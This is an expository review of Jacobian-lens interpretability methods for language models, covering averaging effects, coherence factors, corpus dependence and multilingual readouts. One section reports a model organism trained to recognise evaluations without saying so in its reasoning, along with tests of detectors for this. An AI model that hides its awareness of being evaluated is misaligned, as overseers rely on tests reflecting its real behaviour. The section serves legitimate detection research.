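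The metric is part of the explanation. In Sonnet 4.5, too, the J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, though it is the best at finding intermediate concepts. The GPT-2 replication didn't test intermediate concepts, but it did test the next five tokens, which are closer to what the J-lens should capture, and the J-lens lost there too. Model size probably matters as well, since a model this small may do little multi-step reasoning. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

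The way the Jacobians were combined explains some of the rest. Fitting on 150 texts instead of 30 changed almost nothing, so too little data was not the main problem. Skipping more positions at the start of each text helped a great deal, lowering the typical rank at early layers from 8,320 with none skipped to 1,937 with 16 and 408 with 32. A few unusual positions had evidently distorted the mean. They can't be the whole explanation, because the J-lens still lost at every layer.

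In a separate experiment on GPT-2 medium, the average Jacobian amplified a few directions about ten times too much, mostly those related to punctuation and grammar. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to it, which blends the J-lens with the logit lens, raised the J-lens's next-token prediction score at layer 12 to 0.294, slightly above the logit lens's 0.275. The test was small, but it suggests that the average contained useful information with the wrong weights.

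### A test with known answers

Safety researchers want to know whether a model recognises that someone is testing it, even when it doesn't say so. In November 2026, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues built a test for methods of detecting this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its written reasoning. The sign gave them a label for each prompt, which they tried to predict from activations the model produced before writing the sign.

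For the J-lens, they added up the probabilities of words related to evaluation and compared the total with that for words related to ordinary use. They tried 22 versions of this readout and measured them by *AUC*, the chance that a prompt with the sign scores higher than a prompt without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Prompts | Best J-lens readout | Anthropic's word list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.821 | 0.676 |
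| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.542 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.519 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.446 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 |

Even the best readout was close to guessing on one of the four benchmarks, and picking it from 22 after seeing the scores makes it look better than it would be in practice. The score on BBH is also hard to interpret, because a prompt's first word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

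Averaging may have contributed to this failure, but other causes are easier to see. The choice of words alone moved the median from 0.531 to 0.717. The researchers also fitted the lens on the original model but applied it to the retrained one. Methods that don't average Jacobians did no better. The best linear probe had a median of 0.661, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.632.

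The lens has done better with other concepts. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) uses averaged Jacobians to find the directions for words that express doubt or certainty, then builds from them a score that predicts which answers of a reasoning model are wrong. The score beat established methods across three models and four benchmarks. It also uses the spread of the model's output probabilities, so the result can't be credited to the lens alone. But pushing activations along the same directions made the models hesitate even over simple questions, which is separate evidence that the directions affect behaviour.

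Many tests of these lenses use only a few dozen prompts. *WorkspaceBench*, a newer benchmark with 3,356 questions in 27 families, allows larger comparisons.

### Changing the backward pass but keeping the average

The *R-lens*, which *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) credits to Blank and colleagues, helps to separate the effects of averaging from other problems. It uses the same algorithm as the J-lens except for the derivatives. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of many layers together, so errors can accumulate on the way back to an early layer. The R-lens replaces some of these slopes with simpler quantities from layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that produced the relevance maps of horses and ships. It makes three changes:

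- It treats the number by which the model rescales a vector as a constant.
- It treats the curved part of each activation function as a constant multiplier.
- Where the model multiplies two signals, it gives each of them half of the credit.

None of this changes the model's own calculations. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of fitted lenses, includes matched pairs in which only the gradients differ.

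The R-lens often finds concepts in much earlier layers than the J-lens. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens doesn't show it until layer 14. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size. In an experiment with 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens directions lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions in nearly every model.

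Both lenses average over the same positions and texts, so averaging does not make the J-lens's poor readouts in early layers unavoidable. Much of the problem comes from the derivatives. With the R-lens repair, however, the matrix is no longer an average derivative, so it cannot be interpreted exactly as the average effect of a small step. Experiments are needed to show that its directions influence the model.

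The *J++-lens* of Ayonrinde and Lindsey changes the average as well. As Petrowitsch and colleagues explain, it sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and then adds the eight matrices with weights chosen so that the readout gives the right intermediate concept on a set of practice questions. Clusters with incoherent readouts receive small or negative weights, whereas the plain average counts them in full. The result is still a single matrix for all inputs. The J++-lens gives better readouts than the J-lens, but it also uses the modified backward pass, so the improvement could come from either change.

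## Which directions survive the averaging

The Jacobian lens and its variants each produce one matrix per layer, and an effect that cancels in the averaging can't be recovered from that matrix. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* treats some of this loss as intended. In October 2026, Ostrow and colleagues worked out which directions in the residual stream keep their effect after averaging. They tested the theory on four open models and an artificial task.

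### Shared and context-specific effects

Call a position in a particular text a *context*, c. A small change to the activation there changes the final vectors at later positions, and the number of tokens in between is the *lag*, τ. Let K(c, τ) be the Jacobian for one context and one lag. Ostrow and colleagues average K over the lags from 1 to H, and then over contexts, to get J. (They leave out lag 0, the effect on the current position, which the original lens includes.)

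Suppose that, after the averaging over lags, each context's Jacobian is the sum of a part S that is the same in every context and a part R_c that varies. Then

J = S + E[R_c]

where E[…] is an average over contexts. To see how much of R_c remains, take a direction v of length 1 and draw two contexts c and c′ independently:

‖E[R_c]v‖² = E[(R_c v)·(R_c′ v)]

The right-hand side is the average dot product of two contexts' specific responses to the same change. A dot product is zero when two vectors are at right angles and negative when they point in opposing directions, so context-specific effects average out if the responses in different contexts are unrelated or cancel each other. The responses don't have to be exact opposites, because final vectors have thousands of coordinates and two unrelated vectors of that size are nearly at right angles.

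Ostrow and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let η be the average overlap between two contexts' responses, ignoring its sign, divided by the mean squared size of R_c. If R_c is typically no larger than the strongest shared effect, averaging leaves a remainder of R_c that is at most √η times that effect. An overlap of 1% thus leaves at most 10%. This protects the strongest shared directions, but weaker shared effects could be hidden by the remainder. The paper assumes the condition on the size of R_c and does not measure it in language models.

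A direction can survive the averaging even if its average effect doesn't match its effect in any domain. Any set of Jacobians can be split into its mean, S, and the deviations from it, R_c. In the product example, with 90% of inputs from domain A and 10% from B, the "shared" slope would be 0.8, although the slope is 1 in A and −1 in B. The deviations of +0.2 in A and −1.8 in B still average to zero across the inputs.

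### Magnitude, lag coherence and context coherence

Ostrow and colleagues also give a formula that doesn't require a shared part. Let G_c be the average of K(c, τ) over lags. For a direction v of length 1, they define three numbers:

- *magnitude* = the average of ‖K(c, τ)v‖ over contexts and lags
- *lag coherence* = the average of ‖G_c v‖ over contexts, divided by the magnitude
- *context coherence* = ‖Jv‖, divided by the average of ‖G_c v‖ over contexts

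When we multiply the three together, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, which leaves

‖Jv‖ = context coherence × lag coherence × magnitude

The average of several vectors is never longer than the average of their lengths, so both coherences lie between 0 and 1.

A direction has a large magnitude if later layers amplify it or if its effect lasts for many tokens. For instance, a direction that marks a text as French would affect every later word, while one that marks an open bracket matters only until the bracket closes.

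Lag coherence is high if a change has the same effect at every later position. Ostrow and colleagues give a document's topic as an example of something that stays roughly constant from token to token, and word type as an example of something that changes quickly.

Context coherence is high if a change has the same effect in different texts. It would be low for a direction whose effect depends on an instruction such as "today is opposite day".

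The table shows four directions in a simplified case with two contexts, two lags and a single output.

| Direction | Response in context A (lags 1, 2) | Response in context B (lags 1, 2) | Magnitude | Lag coherence | Context coherence | ‖Jv‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Changes with lag | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes with context | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
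| Reverses with context | 2, 2 | −2, −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four directions change the output by 2 on average, but the lens retains all, half or none of the effect.

If a response always has the same size but reverses sign in a fraction q of contexts, its context coherence is |1 − 2q|. For the same network, this is 0.8 with the 90/10 mix and 0 with an even mix, so context coherence depends on the corpus as well as the network.

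The *singular directions* of J are the input directions that J stretches most, each at right angles to the ones before it, and the amounts of stretch are its *singular values*. The first singular direction has the largest product of the three factors. A direction with magnitude 10 and context coherence 0.2 ranks the same as one with magnitude 2 and context coherence 1, so a large magnitude can make up for poor coherence. A high rank alone therefore doesn't show that a direction means the same thing everywhere.

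The order of averaging also affects how much cancellation is attributed to lags and how much to contexts. If a response is +1 at the first lag and −1 at the second in context A, and the signs are reversed in context B, averaging over lags first gives a lag coherence of zero. Averaging over contexts first would attribute the same cancellation to the contexts.

The lens's readouts use one vector per token, and Ostrow and colleagues show that each of these J-lens vectors is a weighted mix of the singular directions of J. Each direction's weight is its singular value times the alignment between the direction's effect on the final vector and the token's row of the unembedding. A token can therefore have a strong J-lens vector only if some surviving direction promotes or suppresses it.

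### An effect that vanishes and a spectrum that flattens

Two of their examples show how different J can be from the Jacobians it averages. The first has only two directions, e₁ and e₂. A change along e₁ always produces a response of size s along e₁. A change along e₂ produces an equally large response along e₂, but its sign is positive in half the contexts and negative in the other half, and it also flips with every token. The average is

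J = s·e₁e₁ᵀ

so e₂ has disappeared, although the network responds to it as strongly as to e₁ in every context. The flip between contexts would be enough to cause this. If we averaged KᵀK instead of K, as the average gradient outer product does, both directions would remain with equal strength s².

Ostrow and colleagues use the example to separate a direction's influence from its variance. Suppose activations have variance 0.01 along e₁ and 1 along e₂. The only surviving direction, e₁, accounts for about 1% of the variance. Swapping the two variances raises this to 99% without changing any Jacobian. The lens can therefore find directions that explain little of the variance, which is consistent with the small share the original paper reported. But the example doesn't predict a small share, because any share is possible.

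The second example involves no cancellation. Suppose three contexts have the following Jacobians, each of which stretches three fixed directions by different amounts.

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Context B | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Context C | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Average | 37 | 37 | 37 |

In each context, the strongest direction has 100 times the effect of the weakest. The average has the same effect in all three directions, so someone who saw only the average would conclude that no direction matters more than the others. Ostrow and colleagues prove more generally that if matrices have singular values that fall off exponentially, and each sample assigns those values to the directions at random, the average approaches a matrix with equal singular values.

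All the responses in the table are positive and stay on their own axis, so each of the three directions has a context coherence of 1. Context coherence measures only whether the response points the same way in each text, so it can be 1 even when a direction's effect is 100 times stronger in one text than in another.

### Measurements on open models

Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians in each of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B to see where the mean lies among real Jacobians. They used six texts from each of 16 datasets, with eight Jacobians per text. The datasets were Wikipedia in six languages, three kinds of computer code, two kinds of mathematics, dialogues, news, poems, contract clauses and recipes. Each Jacobian relates a small change in the middle layer at one token to the resulting change in the last layer at the next token.

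They then compared the 100 largest singular values of each Jacobian with those of the mean Jacobian on a two-dimensional map. In all four models, the mean was not typical of the individual Jacobians. A similar comparison of the singular directions gave the same result.

A mean that looks unlike every individual Jacobian isn't necessarily bad. Suppose each Jacobian is the sum of a part shared by all inputs and an equally large part that is unrelated from one input to the next. Averaging 768 of them keeps the shared part and shrinks the unrelated part by a factor of about 28, so the mean looks unlike any of them, as intended in the lens's design. We can't tell from the map whether this is happening or whether there is no shared part. The comparison also pools all 16 datasets, so it doesn't show whether the Jacobians for Python differ from those for Swahili.

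A second experiment tested the directions themselves. The researchers fitted a J-lens for each model on 512 articles from WikiText-103, a collection of English Wikipedia text, and took each lens's top 50 singular directions. They measured the three factors on 80 contexts from other sources: news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. They compared these directions with random directions, the directions with the most variance, and directions from two methods designed to find slowly changing or predictable signals.

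The J-lens directions were more coherent than random ones in every model, and all three factors declined steadily from the first direction to the fiftieth. The other methods produced no such clear order. High-variance directions had surprisingly large magnitudes. In Qwen3-14B, they matched the magnitudes of the J-lens directions after the fifth direction.

The definition of singular directions guarantees a large product of the three factors on the fitting text. The new finding is that the order carries over to other text and holds for each factor separately. But the test texts were all in English and included no code, even though the researchers' set of 768 Jacobians covered both code and other languages. They also note that they fitted the lenses on only one dataset and used one layer and one range of lags. This is a serious gap because He and colleagues found that the choice of fitting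 corpus can change a lens's top word.

*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence of cancellation. A model's activations occupy only a small part of the residual stream's space, and this part can be pictured as a curved surface. At each activation, the researchers estimated which small changes stay on the surface and restricted the Jacobian to them. They then divided the squared size of the mean Jacobian by the mean squared size of the individual Jacobians, and compared this ratio for the restricted and full Jacobians. A ratio of 1 means no cancellation.

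In Qwen-2.5 7B, the restricted Jacobians were 0.88 times as coherent as the full ones at layer 12 and 0.13 times as coherent at layer 24. In LLaMA-3.2 3B, the ratio fell from 0.66 at layer 4 to 0.13 at layer 24. In OLMo-2 7B, it fell less, from 0.77 at layer 16 to 0.44 at layer 28.

Part of this decline may come from the restriction itself. The surface is oriented differently at each activation, so each restricted Jacobian keeps a different set of directions. At layer 24 of Qwen-2.5 7B, the restriction keeps roughly 9% of the dimensions. If the kept dimensions were unrelated from one activation to the next, the ratio would be about 0.09 even if the full Jacobian were identical everywhere, and the measured 0.13 is not far above that. The changes a model normally makes do cancel heavily in late layers, but this doesn't show that the network responds to the same change in opposite ways.

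### A task in which a key flips the meaning

In a language model, nobody knows the true coherence of a feature. Ostrow and colleagues therefore built an artificial language in which they could set each factor. Three hidden counters move independently around small rings of positions. One token in five shows their positions and the rest are blank, so predicting the next token requires remembering where the counters were and working out how they have moved since. The researchers derived the lens mathematically for the best possible predictor, a Bayes filter, and compared it with the lens of two-layer transformers they trained on the task.

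To vary lag coherence, they used rings of eight positions and gave the counters speeds of zero, two and four places per step. The theory predicts lag coherences of 1, 0.35 and 0.24. They trained eight transformers, and the lens ranked the counters in this order in all eight when applied to the token embeddings, and in seven when applied to the activations after the first layer.

Ostrow and colleagues also proposed *ω-lenses* to recover effects that cancel across lags. These multiply the response at lag τ by e^(−iωτ), a complex number that rotates by the angle ω with each token. With ω = 0 this is the ordinary lens. With ω = π the multiplier alternates between −1 and +1, so a response that changes sign with every token adds up and a constant one cancels. In the artificial task, each counter stood out when ω matched its speed. They suggest that ω-lenses could find fast-changing information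 such as syntax in real text, but they tested them only on this task. The lenses do not recover effects that cancel between contexts.

To vary context coherence, they gave each counter two positions and added a *key*. The current token shows the counter's true position if the key in the previous token has one value, and the opposite position if it has the other. The same symbol can therefore have opposite meanings, and a predictor has to use the previous token's key to interpret it.

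| How often the token shows the opposite position | Predicted context coherence |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 |
| 12.5% of the time | 0.75 |
| 50% of the time | 0 |

The Bayes filter's lens matched these predictions. The transformers' lens still ranked the counters in the right order, but the results were noisier than in the other experiments, and several of its directions corresponded to things other than the counters, such as the key itself.

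In the transformers, coherence was much higher than the predicted zero for the counter whose symbol was reversed half the time, and lower than predicted for the other two counters. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased towards extracting information that doesn't depend on context.

This could happen if the network uses the key to work out the true position and then stores the result along a direction with one fixed effect. A lens that reads the activation after this step would find a coherent feature. This can't explain the whole result, because coherence was also high in the token embeddings, before the network had combined the symbol with the key. Still, it suggests that the lens may detect a concept at some layers even if the concept's meaning depends on context.

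### Large effects and the choice of norm

Yan and colleagues view the lens as an approximate least-squares predictor. They explain its poor readouts in early layers by errors from curvature and from non-Gaussian activations, both of which are larger there than near the output in Qwen3-8B. The R-lens gives better readouts in early layers, which suggests that errors in the derivatives contribute too.

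Ostrow and colleagues object that activations are too heavy-tailed for a Gaussian argument. This is a valid objection to the claim that the average Jacobian *equals* the best predictor. It is a weaker objection to the measurements, because Yan and colleagues treat the departure from a Gaussian as one of the two errors. The product of three factors holds for any distribution of activations, so the objection doesn't apply to it, but the product doesn't show how well J predicts the output.

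Yan and colleagues also measured how evenly different positions contribute to the average. They define the *energy* of a pair of positions as the squared size of the Jacobian from the earlier position to the later one. Total energy is highest in early layers. At every layer, a small fraction of pairs holds most of the energy, and the concentration increases with depth. Most high-energy pairs either join positions that are the same or close together, or involve one of a few positions that influence many later ones or depend on many earlier ones.

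A plain average gives large Jacobians more weight. If the response to a change is +1 in nine contexts and −9 in a tenth, the average is zero, even though nine of the ten responses are the same.

Yan and colleagues rebuilt the lens from only the pairs with the most energy, using the same 200 texts each time. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept was among the lens's top ten words, and averaged the counts over six tasks.

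| Pairs of positions used | Average count |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Top 50% | 18.6 |
| Top 20% | 22.1 |
| Top 10% | 22.0 |
| Top 1% | 16.5 |

Keeping the top 10–20% of pairs by energy raised the count by about 18%, and keeping only 1% lowered it. With the top 10%, the count rose from 12.8 to 18.3 for arithmetic but fell slightly for two-step facts, from 16.6 to 15.8. So the weaker pairs add mostly noise on some tasks and useful information on others. The result comes from one model, and Yan and colleagues describe the work as still in progress. Selecting pairs by energy also can't prevent cancellation, because energy has no sign.

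The ranking of directions also depends on how one measures the size of an effect. ‖Jv‖ is the length of the change in the final vector, but the model multiplies each coordinate of that vector by a separate gain before the unembedding. Suppose one direction changes the final vector by 30 and another by 5, but the gains shrink the first change to 1 and leave the second at 5. The first direction ranks higher by ‖Jv‖, even though its effect after the gains is one fifth as large as the second's.

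An independent researcher found this problem in Gemma-4-31B, an open model in which the gains shrink some directions about 30 times more than others. A few directions appeared to account for nearly all of the lens's effect when the researcher measured it by the length of the change in the final vector, but adding them to the activations barely changed the model's output text. Once the researcher took the gains into account, those directions turned out to be unimportant.

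Measuring the change in all the token scores caused a different problem. In early layers, the top directions slightly boosted very many tokens, most of which the model would hardly ever produce. The researcher therefore ranked directions by how much they change the model's output probabilities. At layer 30, the strongest direction by this measure ran from British spelling and personal narration at one end to corporate language at the other. Adding this direction to the activations or subtracting it shifted a made-up village history between an account of lords and manors and one of economic growth. This exploration is informal and unfinished.

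This problem affects statements about which directions dominate J, including the rankings for the four open models, because those rankings use the plain length of the final vector. It doesn't affect the lens's word lists, which already include the gains.

### One exact Jacobian or the average of many

To see what averaging gains or loses, Mackey and colleagues read the same activations with the average Jacobian and with the exact Jacobian for each activation in its own text, a comparison missing from the robustness tests on Claude. They scored each readout on its distance from the model's real output, measured by KL divergence (zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical), and on the median rank of a known intermediate concept in the list of words. Lower is better for both.

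| Average Jacobian / exact Jacobian | Qwen-2.5 7B | OLMo-2 7B | LLaMA-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real output | 10.4 / 6.8 | 7.3 / 4.1 | 4.7 / 3.3 |
| Rank of concept: two-step facts | 5 / 45 | 15 / 74 | 16 / 18 |
| Rank of concept: other languages | 6 / 53 | 9 / 89 | 3 / 23 |
| Rank of concept: misspelled words | 65.5 / 194.5 | 14.5 / 353 | 2 / 98.5 |
| Rank of concept: arithmetic | 35 / 1 | 7 / 1 | 7 / 3 |

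The exact Jacobian was closer than the average to the real output in all three models, as expected, since the output depends on what the model does with the activation in that text. The average was better at naming the hidden concept in three of the tasks shown, often by a wide margin. Mackey and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text adds noise to the exact Jacobian. This is the most direct support so far for the original reason for averaging.

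Arithmetic is the exception. There the exact Jacobian ranked the intermediate result higher in every model, and first in two. This may be because a number's effect depends on the rest of the calculation. For example, 21 leads to 42 in 21 × 2 but to 28 in 21 + 7, so little of its effect is common to all texts. Swapping J-lens vectors in Claude also worked worst for number words.

Whether losing context-specific effects helps or hurts therefore depends on the question. The lens removes them to show which concept an activation would usually lead the model to mention. Someone who wants to know what the activation is doing in a particular calculation or conversation needs those effects, and averaging over more inputs will not recover them. The exact Jacobian can show them, and applying it to one activation takes only about one extra pass through the network.

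## How the fitting corpus changes the readout

An exact Jacobian depends on the model and one text, while an average Jacobian depends on the model and the *fitting corpus*, the texts a researcher chooses to average over. Two people who study the same model with the same code can therefore get different lenses. In the tests on Claude, restricting the kind of text didn't meaningfully improve the lens, but those tests scored whole lenses, not individual readouts. He et al. found that in two open models, the readout for a fixed activation changes with the fitting corpus, often from one language to another. They call this *corpus conditionality*.

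### The same activations through different lenses

For both Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, the researchers fitted one Jacobian lens on 100 English web texts and another on 100 Chinese web texts. They ran each model on 80 prompts, kept the activations at the last position of each prompt, and read them with both of that model's lenses. Because the activations are identical in the two readings, any difference must come from the lens.

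One prompt states in Chinese that the capital of China is Beijing, then stops just before naming the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English lens ranks "London" first, while the Chinese lens ranks 伦敦 (Chinese for London) first.

The table gives the percentage of prompts on which two lenses rank different tokens first. The four layers are 22, 26, 28 and 31 in Ministral and 21, 24, 26 and 29 in Qwen. Each lens uses 100 texts unless the row lists a different number.

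| Lenses compared | 1st layer | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral: English and Chinese | 100 | 85 | 66 | 64 |
| Ministral: English and Chinese, new texts | 100 | 85 | 70 | 65 |
| Ministral: two English lenses | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ministral: two Chinese lenses | 10 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen: English and Chinese | 80 | 66 | 51 | 62 |
| Qwen: English and Chinese, 300 texts | 79 | 61 | 54 | 64 |
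| Qwen: English and German | 80 | 78 | 50 | 29 |
| Qwen: English and German, 300 texts | 87 | 78 | 51 | 27 |
| Qwen: English and Chinese, ridge lenses | 91 | 94 | 78 | 24 |
| Qwen: English Jacobian and English ridge | 92 | 62 | 49 | 49 |

The rows that compare two lenses of the same language serve as a control for sampling noise. A hundred texts is a small sample, so any two samples produce slightly different matrices, and a slight difference can swap two words with nearly equal scores. An English and a Chinese lens could therefore disagree even if language had no effect. The researchers measured this noise by fitting two Ministral lenses per language on sets of texts with no overlap. Lenses of the same language disagreed on 1–10% of prompts, compared with 64–100% for lenses of different languages.

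The Qwen results lack this control because each combination of language and sample size had only one fit. But tripling the number of texts, which should have reduced noise, left the rates about the same.

Neither check isolates the effect of language, because English and Chinese web pages also differ in topic and style, which might affect a lens too. Fitting lenses on translations of the same texts would help separate these effects.

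Saini and colleagues ran a similar stability check on their image lens. Lenses fitted on each half of their 100 images overlapped with the lens fitted on all 100 by 0.935–0.963, where 1 means identical. This test is more lenient because the full set includes each half. It measures only sampling noise, not the effect of using a different kind of image.

Different scripts alone can't explain the disagreement between lenses. The English and German lenses disagreed on most prompts at the first two layers, even though the languages share an alphabet and the researchers left out words that look alike in both. Their disagreement rate then fell to under 30%. Some convergence is inevitable because all Jacobian lenses become the identity matrix at the last layer, but the English and Chinese lenses still disagreed on more than 60% of prompts at the latest layer tested.

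*Ridge lenses* are linear maps fitted by regression with a penalty on large weights, much like the tuned lens. At the first three layers, they depended on the corpus even more than the Jacobian lenses did, so this dependence is not limited to averaged derivatives. In the last row, the English texts stay the same and only the fitting method changes, which alters the top word on at least 49% of prompts.

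The fitting corpus can change which language a model seems to be using. For each prompt, He and colleagues recorded the most common script among the top tokens across layers. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, this was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. The script did not differ between lenses on prompts whose answer is the same token in both languages, such as a digit. It also differed less often with lenses fitted on 300 texts, so the rate of 39 in 80 may not hold for the 1,000 texts in the original recipe.

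### Why an English corpus gives English words

The split between shared and context-specific effects suggests how this could happen. Suppose an activation that represents London raises the scores of "London" and 伦敦 by 5 each in every text. In English texts, the later layers add 1 to the effect on "London" and subtract 1 from the effect on 伦敦. In Chinese texts, they do the reverse. The average effects on "London" and 伦敦 are then 6 and 4 over English texts, 4 and 6 over Chinese texts, and 5 each over an equal mix.

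| Fitting corpus | London | 伦敦 |
|---|---|---|
| All English | 6 | 4 |
| 90% English | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 60% English | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| All Chinese | 4 | 6 |

When most of the fitting corpus is English, the lens ranks "London" first, even for an activation from a Chinese text. The direction has mostly the same effect in both languages, and its context coherence would be 0.98 with an even mix. But the top word depends on the small part of the effect that differs, so changing the corpus can change the top word even when a direction has nearly the same effect in every text.

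In this example, the lens reads the same content with every corpus and only the label changes. Testing whether real lenses behave this way requires a measure of content that doesn't depend on which word comes first.

### Splitting a word's score into shared features

He and colleagues built such a measure, which they call *Sparse Readout Prism*. It uses the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights per token. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild its inputs from a few reusable pieces, finds a dictionary of directions called *features*. Each token's row w is then approximately a weighted sum of a few features:

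w = μ + Σ zᵢdᵢ + r

Here μ is the average row, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, zᵢ is the token's weight on that feature, and r is the part the dictionary does not reconstruct. Most weights are zero. In the main comparisons, a row uses at most 128 features for Qwen and 256 for Ministral.

A lens turns an activation into a vector u, and the token's score is the dot product u·w. Substituting the sum for w gives

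score = u·μ + Σ zᵢ(u·dᵢ) + u·r

Each term zᵢ(u·dᵢ) is one feature's contribution to the score. The dictionary comes from the unembedding and doesn't change with the lens, so a feature means the same thing in both an English and a Chinese reading.

For example, when the smaller model Qwen3.5-2B processes "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scores "bug" 20.37 points above "insect". The features contribute 20.43 points and the remainder contributes −0.06. The largest contributions come from features related to software defects. One of the features that support "bug" here also has large weights for "flaw" and for the Chinese and Russian words for "defect".

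In a test on 8,009 differences between two tokens' scores across six models, the decomposition's features alone identified the higher-scoring token 92.6% of the time, with a median error of 10.1% in the size of the difference. The training gave extra weight to tokens that the model predicts in English text, so the dictionary may describe English words better than Chinese ones.

He and colleagues compared two lenses by finding the *dominant feature* of each reading, the one that contributes most to the top token's score. In the London example, both words have the same dominant feature. The table shows the percentage of cases in which two lenses had the same dominant feature, for the same layers as before.

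| Lenses compared | 1st layer | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: English and Chinese | 26 | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| Qwen: English and German | 36 | 63 | 81 | 80 |
| Qwen: English and Chinese, ridge lenses | 11 | 40 | 60 | 72 |
| Ministral: English and Chinese | 44 | 78 | 76 | 66 |
| Ministral: two English lenses | 96 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Ministral: two Chinese lenses | 84 | 95 | 99 | 99 |

These figures include prompts on which both lenses show the same word, where a shared feature is expected. When the English and Chinese lenses showed different words, the dominant feature was the same in 44% of cases on Qwen and 60–61% on Ministral, so the London pattern is common but far from universal.

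He and colleagues compared the full lists of contributions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical proportions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.98–0.99 for two Ministral lenses of the same language and about 0.70 for an English and a Chinese lens on either model. For different concepts from the same kind of task, it was below 0.10. Even without the dominant features, the similarity across languages stayed above 0.50. The English and Chinese lenses evidently read much of the same content, but a similarity of 0.70 also means that the corpus affects more than just the choice between translations.

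The effect of changing the corpus depends heavily on the layer. At later layers, it seems to alter the word in the readout more than the concept. At the first layer tested, the English and Chinese lenses for Qwen had the same dominant feature on only 26% of prompts, so the apparent concept may change as well. This is a serious problem because the Jacobian lens is most useful in earlier layers, where the logit lens fails.

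The exact percentages also depend on the dictionary. Retraining it from a different random start may spread one feature's words over several features. On Ministral, a smaller dictionary gave a similar overlap between the full lists, which suggests the overall similarity is more dependable than the count of shared dominant features.

### Whether multilingual models think in English

The readout's dependence on the fitting corpus matters for an older dispute about how language models handle languages other than English. Many models learn mostly from English text but work well in other languages, and some people have concluded that these models translate a question into English, solve it, and translate the answer back.

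*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations and then asks for the Chinese for "fleur" (flower). The researchers used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent at each layer. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, neither word was likely in the first 40. The English word was more likely than the Chinese one from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word was more likely in the last ten.

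"Do Llamas Work in English?" avoids the tuned lens because that lens might have produced the Chinese answer too early, hiding the English stage the experiment was meant to detect.

Wendler and colleagues propose that the model works with abstract concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. In the middle layers, most of each activation pointed in directions that have little effect on word scores, so it contained a lot of information besides an English word. They also point to tokenisation as a possible factor. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian ones, and the English stage was weaker where the language had its own tokens. A lens that shows only single tokens may display an English word partly because the other language has no single token for the concept.

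Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found a similar English stage for French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, mainly for words that carry a lot of meaning. They also steered the output by adding vectors to the activations, and vectors computed from English text worked better than vectors computed from text in the prompt's language.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* adds an example from the Jacobian lens. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 (small), Claude answers 大 (big). At intermediate layers, the lens shows "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer. The paper suggests that the model "in some sense 'thinks in English'" and keeps track of the language it should answer in.

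The result from He and colleagues undermines this argument's inference that the computation is in English because a fitted lens shows English words. A lens fitted on Chinese text might show Chinese words for the same activation. If most of the texts used to fit Claude's lens were in English, "big" could rank first even if the underlying concept favoured neither language.

This objection doesn't apply to the findings of Wendler and Schut and their colleagues, because the logit lens has no fitting corpus. The logit lens also shows "big" or "large" for the Chinese prompt in Claude. But Petrowitsch and colleagues cite earlier work in which its readouts were biased towards some tokens and unreliable in early layers, and in which it failed entirely on the models BLOOM and OPT. Agreement between the two lenses is therefore only partly reassuring.

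Experiments that change the activations are stronger evidence. When the Anthropic researchers swapped the lens vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", Claude's Chinese answer changed from 大 to 长 (long). This shows that the model uses something along those directions to produce a Chinese word, but not that the directions are English. The vectors for "big" and 大 may have a lot in common, and swapping vectors from a Chinese lens might work just as well. Trying both swaps on the same prompts would be a fairer test. Schut and colleagues' steering comparison comes closer to this because it compares the effects of vectors from different languages.

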